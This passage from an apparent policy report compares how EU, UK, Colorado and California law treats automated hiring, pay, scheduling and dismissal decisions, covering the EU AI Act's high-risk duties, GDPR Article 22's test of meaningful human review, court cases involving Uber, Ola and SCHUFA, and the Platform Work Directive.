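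The table applies only while employers keep their cut-offs fixed. The 70% of applicants who pass everywhere can take only one job each, so employers with posts still to fill would have to lower their cut-offs and reach some of the other 30%. But cut-offs could stay fixed for quite a long time, because an employer with thousands of applications for one post has no need to lower its own.

The count also doesn't measure whether the same people lose out each time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so the people at the bottom will change. That is a fair description of good software, but an applicant whose game results stay on file for 330 days can't improve them during that time. It is uncertain whether one person being out of work for a year is worse than four people being out for a quarter each. Fallick and colleagues found that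 longer spells without work did more damage, but also that a single quarter had lasting effects.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to the exclusion itself. In their 2022 article on "algorithmic leviathans", which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, they argue that systematic exclusion is wrong even when its victims don't belong to a recognisable group such as a race or sex. In later work, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative spread the exclusion across more people, and she suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that having a person glance at a résumé does little for an applicant who still doesn't get the job. But this seems to overlook that a recruiter who reads the résumé may notice what the model missed, which would change who gets the job.

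### Five decisions compared

The next table applies the five dimensions to common employment decisions. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, and only the first row draws on the long-run studies of job loss.

| Decision | Severity | Duration | Reversibility | People affected | Power to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | High | Months to decades | Difficult | One worker and a household each time | Depends on who is hiring |
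| Rejection at first screening | Low alone, high if repeated | Usually short | Easy until someone fills the post | Often thousands per vacancy | Good, unless other employers' software agrees |
| Promotion | Moderate | Until the next opening | Difficult once a colleague has the post | A few candidates | Fair, and the worker keeps a wage meanwhile |
| Pay setting | Low to moderate | Often years | Easy, with back pay | Potentially the whole workforce | Fair if other employers pay more |
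| Shift scheduling | Usually low | Days or weeks | Easy before the shift | Potentially the whole workforce | Poor for workers without savings |

First screening looks trivial in the severity column but serious in the "People affected" column. The pymetrics positions received an average of 2,404 applications each, and the models did not recommend about 42% of applicants, or roughly 1,000 people per position. A fault that harms each of them only slightly can still do more harm in total than one unfair dismissal.

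The harm from a pay error builds up over time. If software sets a starting salary 2% below the $50,000 it should be, the employee loses $1,000 in the first year. With annual raises of 3%, the total loss reaches about $11,500 over ten years, and the employee may never find out.

Scheduling decisions vary the most in impact, which shows that a decision's category is at best a rough guide to how much it matters. Moving a shift by an hour is a nuisance, but a system that cuts an hourly worker from 24 hours a week to 16 takes away a third of her pay. While it lasts, that is a larger loss than the 25% Jacobson and colleagues found for workers who had lost their jobs.

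### Grading the field or the decision

Despite this variety, the first argument for treating all employment software as high-risk is simplicity. An employer that grades each decision has to estimate effects it can't observe, and has an incentive to rate them as small. The Canadian officials who rated the effects of a hiring tool as "little to no impact" published their reasoning for anyone to check, which most private employers would not do.

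Workers are also in a weak position to object. An applicant can't ask for a different screening method without risking her application, and an employee who complains about an appraisal system may fear losing her job, which would be expensive. Customers in other markets can stop buying a bad product, but employers buy this software, and the people it assesses wrongly have little influence over which product employers choose.

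An employer can grade its software honestly and still misjudge the impact, because it may not see that other employers' software makes the same mistakes. Regulators may miss the pattern too. Bommasani and colleagues note that people rejected everywhere may have no legally protected trait in common, and that the workforce statistics employers file in the United States can't be linked across employers. Measures of market concentration don't help much, because models from different companies can reject the same people.

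The argument for grading each decision is mostly about cost and reviewers' attention. A firm with 200 hourly workers might make 52,000 shift assignments, 2,000 rejections and ten dismissals a year, and have 300 hours for human review. Equal review would give each decision about 20 seconds. If the firm doesn't review ordinary shift assignments and spends five hours on each dismissal, it has seven and a half minutes for each rejection. A rule requiring equal care for every decision would make the review of dismissals worthless. It might also discourage a small employer from using a harmless scheduling tool that its staff would like.

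This objection is strong against requiring a person to review every decision. It is much weaker against duties that apply once to a whole system, such as testing it before use and comparing pass rates, because the cost of a test doesn't grow with the number of shifts. A legislator could therefore apply system-wide duties to all automated employment decisions and require individual review only for those that are severe and hard to undo, including a cut in hours large enough to resemble a dismissal.

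Initial screening doesn't fit either treatment well. A recruiter who reads rejected applications may find some good candidates, but can't tell when many other employers have rejected the same person. Vendors can, because they hold an applicant's results from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues want public agencies to explore using their investigative powers to get that data.

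## What does the EU AI Act require for employment systems?

The European Union's AI Act grades AI systems using a list of sensitive uses, which includes most software that judges applicants or workers. The Act bans a few practices, such as emotion recognition at work, and attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, here the employer. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out, so it covers an American company that screens applicants for its Paris office from Chicago.

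Employers don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many web pages still give the old date.

### Which tools are on the list

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It therefore probably doesn't cover a filter that applies a fixed rule, such as the one for a payroll certificate.

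The provider of an AI system checks whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Point 4 of the annex covers employment in two parts:

- recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates;
- decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or termination, the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour.

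The fullest guide to these phrases is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The Commission interprets the employment category broadly, to include freelancers and platform workers. "Termination" can mean permanently deactivating a platform account or letting software decide not to renew a fixed-term contract.

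Some shift-scheduling systems are high-risk. A scheduler that favours punctual workers, or those who rarely decline a shift, is high-risk because it allocates work based on behaviour. One that matches shifts only to workers' stated availability usually isn't. But a significant change to someone's regular hours counts as a decision about the terms of work, so a system that cut a worker's week from 24 hours to 16 would probably be high-risk whatever data it used. Moving a worker's lunch break within a shift would not make a system high-risk.

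These guidelines are still a draft, although the Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a privacy-software company, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December. According to the introductory part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

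### How a listed tool can escape

A tool on the list isn't high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The first is that it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data. The second is that it improves work a person has already finished. The third is that it detects patterns in past decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. The fourth is that it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files. The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly and treats them as exhaustive, so a provider can't gain an exemption by arguing on other grounds that its product is harmless.

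None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions. It could qualify for the exception on detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

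The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exception. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, where employers can look it up. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. If the exception applies, neither the provider nor the employer has any of the high-risk duties described below.

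### Three tools put through the test

An interview scheduler compares calendars, offers applicants a time and sends reminders. The European Commission considers it exempt, even though it is used in recruitment, because its task is purely logistical. It would lose that exemption if it gave the best slots to the applicants it rated most suitable. It could also lose it if it were part of a larger system whose combined output influences selection. The Commission treats such a combination as a single system, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts that each look harmless.

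A résumé ranker is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Assigning a score is a value judgement rather than a narrow procedural task. The ranker also profiles applicants by using their personal data to predict how well they would do the job, so no exception applies. A tool that only extracts degrees and previous employers from résumés and stores them in a searchable database is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if the vendor adds labels such as "high fit" and "low fit".

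Whether a tool that drafts appraisals is high-risk depends on what the manager has done before using it. If the manager has already evaluated the employee and chosen a rating, and the tool only improves the wording and flags possibly biased phrases, the Commission exempts it because it improves finished human work. The Commission would also exempt a tool that compiles attendance records for the manager without scoring or flagging anyone. But software that uses sales figures and customer ratings to draft a verdict on the employee is evaluating performance, so it is high-risk even if the manager edits every sentence. A tool that expands a manager's three bullet points into a full appraisal is harder to classify. It probably isn't exempt as a writing aid, since the tool in the Commission's exempt example creates no new content.

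Managers can also do much of this with a general-purpose chatbot whose provider never intended it for appraisals or hiring. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can become a provider under Article 25. One way is to change a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that builds its own résumé ranker on a chatbot's model would probably take on a provider's duties. It is less clear whether the same applies when one manager pastes a few résumés into a chatbot.

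### Human review doesn't lower the grade

Under the draft guidelines, a ranker's classification doesn't depend on whether it makes the decision or only advises a recruiter, because involving a person doesn't change what the tool is for. The European Commission's high-risk examples include a ranker whose users are free to review and override its recommendations but rely on its rankings as a main input. For tools that manage workers, "decisions" likewise include those a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the software.

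Human involvement can help a provider only if it shows that the software's task is limited. The writing assistant, for example, qualifies because the manager has finished the evaluation before the software processes it. Adding an "approve" button to a ranking tool doesn't have the same effect.

The EU grades a system by its purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the grade. In Canada, safeguards can lower a system's level and so remove the requirement that a person make the decision. The EU's approach seems better, since a provider classifies its product before selling it and can't know how carefully each customer will review the output. But it also means that an employer whose recruiters read every résumé has the same duties as one whose recruiters read only the first fifty.

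When the Commission considers adding new uses to Annex III, it must take into account whether a person can override the system. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires it to consider how many people a system could harm, whether the harm is reversible, and how far those affected depend on the outcome or have less power than the deployer. Employment decisions differ in similar ways, but the Act applies these criteria to whole categories of use, not to individual decisions.

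### What providers must build and employers must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a résumé ranker does. But an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, and the article doesn't specify how many of the software's mistakes an overseer should catch.

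Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the system's ranking lacks that authority, however well trained. Support presumably includes enough time, but the article sets no minimum.

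The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Employers must separately inform anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including applicants. The table lists the main duties on each side.

| Subject | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Makes it possible to understand, override and stop the system | Appoints competent overseers with authority and support |
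| Instructions | Writes instructions for use | Follows them |
| Data | Checks the data used to develop the system for quality and possible bias | Ensures that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Risk | Tests the system and manages its risks throughout its life | Monitors the system, and suspends use and reports serious risks |
| Records | Keeps technical documentation and builds in automatic logging | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
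| Transparency | Registers the system in the EU database | Informs workers, their representatives and others affected |

Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. Providers of employment systems do this without an outside body. Public employers have extra duties, including assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights, which most private employers don't have to do.

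The Digital Omnibus weakened a general training duty that already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter rule about overseers' competence remains, but it doesn't apply to employment systems until December 2027.

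### Does the Act forbid hiring decisions without a human?

The AI Act does not forbid employers to let software make the final hiring decision, although this is a common claim. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee and override, and Article 26 requires the employer to appoint people to do this. Neither requires someone to approve each decision or read each application. The European Commission also notes that using AI to make decisions about the workforce isn't in itself unlawful under the Act.

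The legislators wrote explicit rules where they wanted a person to check each result, but they wrote none for hiring or dismissal. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally prohibits the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. When police use such identification live in public places, Article 5 also forbids basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

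An employer could therefore let a ranker reject everyone who scores below 75, including the payroll applicant with 71, while a trained employee monitors pass rates, checks samples and can stop the system. But Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an authority might find occasional sampling too weak for software that fires people. If the provider's instructions require a person to approve every rejection, the employer would have to comply. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

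### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Under the Act, an employer must tell an applicant when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If she is rejected, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86, and the employer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't give her any right to have a person review her application.

This right applies if the employer based its decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal clearly has such effects. A rejected application probably does too, though an employer might dispute this if the applicant had little chance of getting the job.

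An explanation may show that the software misread an applicant's résumé, for example by counting parental leave as unemployment. She could then ask the employer to look again, but the Act wouldn't require the employer to do so. She could also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority can investigate whether the provider and employer followed the rules, but it doesn't decide who should get the job.

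It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, which had a general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a résumé ranker as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that it doesn't have to give her an explanation until then.

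### The ban on emotion recognition

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the EU has banned employers since February 2025 from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's separate guidelines on banned practices extend the ban to recruitment.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voices and typing patterns. Interview software may not rate an applicant's enthusiasm from her face, and call-centre software may not judge an agent's mood from his voice, even if a person reviews the results. The ban doesn't cover software that analyses only the words in an interview transcript, because text isn't biometric data, but such software is high-risk if it scores the applicant.

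### The timetable and the case for delay

The Digital Omnibus delayed the employment duties by 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026), six days before the duties would have started.

The main argument for the delay is that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply with the Act. The Commission requested these standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

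Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues in its recitals that keeping the original date would have put effective application of the rules at risk and could have raised costs significantly. Without standards, two careful providers might interpret the same requirement differently, and one might have to rebuild its product later. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in August 2026.

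The main drawback of the delay is that employers can keep using these systems for another 16 months without having to meet the Act's requirements for testing, notice and trained overseers. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply, but neither covers all of these requirements.

Some products can go much longer without meeting the high-risk rules, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when those rules start to apply. The Omnibus clarifies that the grace period covers every unit of the same type and model. If a vendor sells the first copy of a ranker in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The grace period also covers deployers, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that regularly replaces the language model inside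 its product may lose this protection sooner, but it isn't clear which updates count as significant.

The case for delay is much stronger for providers than for employers. A provider needs to know which tests and documents will satisfy the authorities. An employer can't follow instructions its vendor hasn't written, but it doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, or to give a recruiter the authority to override the ranking. The legislators could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the rest.

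## When does European law treat a decision as automated if a person approved it?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so employers can't put off complying with it as they can with the AI Act's high-risk duties. An employer might hope to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software produces, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

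### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is produced by automated processing alone and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. A rejected application usually doesn't, but the GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of a covered decision. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection regulators, also treat the denial of a job opportunity as a significant effect.

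Because a single rejection may have little effect on a particular applicant, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) asks whether that kind of decision could significantly affect people, even if it didn't in the case at hand. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice to the Dutch government about tax software, gives more weight to effects that last, recur or carry over into other settings.

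Article 22 is worded as an individual right, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or union membership.

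Employers can't easily use the consent exception, because applicants may expect to lose their chance of the job if they refuse. The contract exception is more promising. The Working Party's guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications has a weaker case, since one recruiter could read them all in about a week.

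An employer that relies on either exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The payroll applicant could then have someone reconsider her rejection, a right the AI Act doesn't give her.

### Approval without influence

If any click by a person counted as human involvement, an employer could avoid the prohibition by adding an "approve" button. The applicant would also lose her right to contest the decision, even though the recruiter had only clicked the button.

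The Working Party warned that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, repeats the Working Party's test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

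In its advice on tax software, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also required the person to intervene after the software reaches its result but before the decision affects anyone. Review on request after a rejection comes too late to meet this requirement, though it can serve as a safeguard when one of the exceptions applies. The reviewer must also understand how the software works and how it influenced the decision. In July 2025, the Dutch regulator published fuller guidance that requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

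None of these regulators sets a minimum time per case, but a very short review time can still be evidence that the review wasn't meaningful. A recruiter who approves 950 rejections in an hour spends an average of 3.8 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to consider all the relevant data about a candidate. A record with no overrides is weaker evidence, because the recruiter may have read every file carefully and agreed with every result.

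### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided two cases against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing platform. In doing so, it examined a company's claim that humans had reviewed its decisions. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British union, had supported the cases.

One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that the software only flagged cases for specialist employees to investigate, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. As Uber described it, the procedure was stricter than the one many employers use for dismissals.

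The appeal court wanted evidence that Uber's employees had influenced the outcome. Uber hadn't shown what the employees had examined or how qualified they were to judge it, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber closed their accounts. The court concluded that the human involvement was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did in individual cases, not just a description of the procedure.

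The other two cases were mainly about access to information. Ola assigned drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which affected the work they got, and it made automatic deductions from their pay. The court treated these as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain them. It reached similar conclusions about Uber's systems for allocating rides and setting prices. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the court took into account that the decisions repeatedly affected drivers' incomes. A shift-scheduling system that gives one worker slightly fewer hours every week might have a significant effect for the same reason.

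In a much larger case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The complaint came from 171 French drivers. The regulator also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said the violations had since stopped.

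In the Uber case, the Dutch regulator found no human review. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber disputes this, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson who said the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half the 4% maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

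### When the score is the decision

In the drivers' cases, the same company ran the software and acted on the result. But often one company produces a score and another uses it, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to share her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to lend. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal asked the Court of Justice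 whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was plainly automated. Its effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

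The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ couldn't rely on her rights in practice. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to her, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts Article 22 duties on the agency as well as the lender.

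The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 with a token approver, since the score still counts as an automated decision when a bank employee approves the refusal. But this depends on how closely lenders follow the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about the banks' behaviour. If lenders often departed from the same score, producing it might not be a decision at all.

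### A résumé ranker after SCHUFA

The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on a résumé ranker. The next table gives the likely result for different ways of using one. Apart from the first row, where the law is fairly clear, the entries are inferences from SCHUFA and the regulators' tests.

| What the employer does | Is a rejection solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The system rejects everyone who scores below 75 | Yes |
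| A recruiter confirms the rejections in bulk without opening the files | Almost certainly |
| A recruiter reads the top 50 of 1,000 résumés | Probably, for the 950 unread applicants |
| A recruiter reads every résumé but nearly always follows the score | Possibly, if the score settles the outcome |
| A recruiter reads every résumé and often departs from the score | Probably not |

The third row matters most because it describes ordinary practice. Suppose the recruiter interviews eight of the 50 applicants and rejects the other 42. The software alone then accounts for 950 of the 992 rejections, or 96%, even though the employer can truthfully say that a person chose the interviewees.

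The employer might reply that the software rejected nobody and only determined the reading order. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered a similar case in its tax advice, where software picked some tax returns for an official to check. The regulator thought that an ordinary check wouldn't normally affect the taxpayer significantly, and taxpayers whose returns nobody reads just get an assessment. In hiring, though, the people who need protection are those the software doesn't select for human attention, because an applicant whose résumé nobody reads doesn't get the job.

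The fourth row is less clear because the Court of Justice didn't say what share of decisions must follow a score before a company "draws strongly" on it. A recruiter might read every résumé properly and still agree with a good ranker 95% of the time. It would be odd to call those decisions solely automated because the software was usually right, but the agreement rate alone can't distinguish this recruiter from one who follows the score without thinking.

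It is also uncertain how often the ranker's vendor would be responsible. SCHUFA decided for itself how to score people and supplied the results to many lenders. If a vendor instead only processes applications on one employer's instructions, the employer would normally have the Article 22 duties. A vendor that reuses an applicant's test results for several employers, as pymetrics did, looks more like a credit agency.

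### What the applicant can learn

A person subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment, and the dispute reached the Court after attempts to enforce that order failed.

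The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the company could show how much different personal data would have changed the result. An employer could likewise tell the payroll applicant that another year's experience would have raised her score from 71 to 76.

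Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. It is unclear whether the AI Act's right to an explanation applies yet. An applicant can already use the GDPR's right, but she may first have to show that the decision was solely automated, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

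Perhaps few people will use their right to human intervention in automated decisions. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had this right.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. Platforms cannot rely on the exceptions in Article 22 to automate these decisions. The rule also protects self-employed workers, who make up much of the platforms' workforce.

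Other rights apply whether software takes a decision or only supports it, so a person's approval doesn't remove them. The worker can ask for an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

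The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing this work. Without such protection, a reviewer with a target for closing fraud cases might approve a doubtful deactivation to protect her job. The AI Act requires authority and support for overseers but has no equivalent ban on punishing them.

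Errors in deactivation seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports, and Texas has different rules from the EU, but they suggest that a person reviewing deactivations before they took effect would have had many errors to correct.

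A platform could still appoint someone to sign every deactivation, because the phrase "taken by a human being" doesn't specify how much thought the decision requires. The duties on staffing and competence make that practice harder to defend, and national courts may apply the test of meaningful involvement from Article 22.

Only four of the 27 EU countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and its government didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform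 work.

Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. A courier in Berlin must therefore still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, and on existing German law. Even in countries that have adopted the directive's human-decision rule, it covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect a warehouse employee whose manager signs a dismissal prepared by software.

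### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, employers may generally let software make significant decisions alone. They no longer need to rely on one of the three exceptions, but they still need a lawful basis for using the data. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

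In return, the employer must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. So a British employer could reject the payroll applicant automatically at 71 points and review her case only if she asked. In the EU, the same employer would first have to show that an exception applied.

The Act itself defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Purely symbolic approval doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but the Act doesn't specify how many résumés a recruiter must read. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

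The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, made almost 300 recommendations after its 2024 audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender or ethnicity from an applicant's name. Such guesses matter more under the new Act, because a decision that uses inferred ethnicity may fall under the stricter rules for sensitive data.

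The ICO has since drafted guidance on automated decision-making. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the draft addresses an "extremely narrow area", because it covers only consequential decisions without meaningful human involvement. The Act itself sets this limit, so the ICO can't extend the safeguards to every recruiter who uses a score. But the limit gives employers a reason to claim meaningful involvement. If the claim succeeds, an applicant whose résumé a recruiter glanced at has fewer rights than one rejected by software alone.

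### Proposals to change the EU rules

The European Commission also wants to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 it proposed a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's duties. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which software may decide alone, and would specify that software can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

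This change could matter a great deal for hiring. An employer with 1,000 applications could argue that automatic rejection was necessary even though a recruiter had time to read them. It would still have to show why it needed the decision for the contract. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's deactivations would have been different under this text. That may be true of the prohibition, but Uber would still have had to inform drivers and offer human intervention.

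In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workplaces, under which only a person could decide on hiring, dismissal, pay changes or discipline. The request doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page mentions guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive. For now, employees outside platform work depend on Article 22 and whatever protection their national labour law provides.

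## When do Colorado and California require a person to review an employment decision?

Neither Colorado nor California generally requires a person to approve a rejection before an employer sends it. Under rules that apply in both states from 1 January 2027, software may turn down the payroll applicant at 71 points without anyone reading her résumé. In Colorado she can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, within limits, but in California she usually can't because the state's privacy rules make an exception for hiring tools. A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027.

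California's rules, like the EU's Article 22, stop applying once a person plays a real part in the decision, but Colorado's rules presume that a score influenced any recruiter who saw it unless the employer proves otherwise.

### Colorado's second attempt

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI law in May 2024, but only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Seyfarth reports that legislators deadlocked repeatedly and, after a failed special session, postponed the law until June 2026. They replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, largely following proposals from a working group Polis had convened.

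The 2024 law would have required employers to use reasonable care, run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. The new Act omits all of these requirements, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* notes that employers and developers also no longer have to report known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination to the state's Attorney General. The law firm Proskauer calls the old requirements onerous and says the law had worried employers since 2024.

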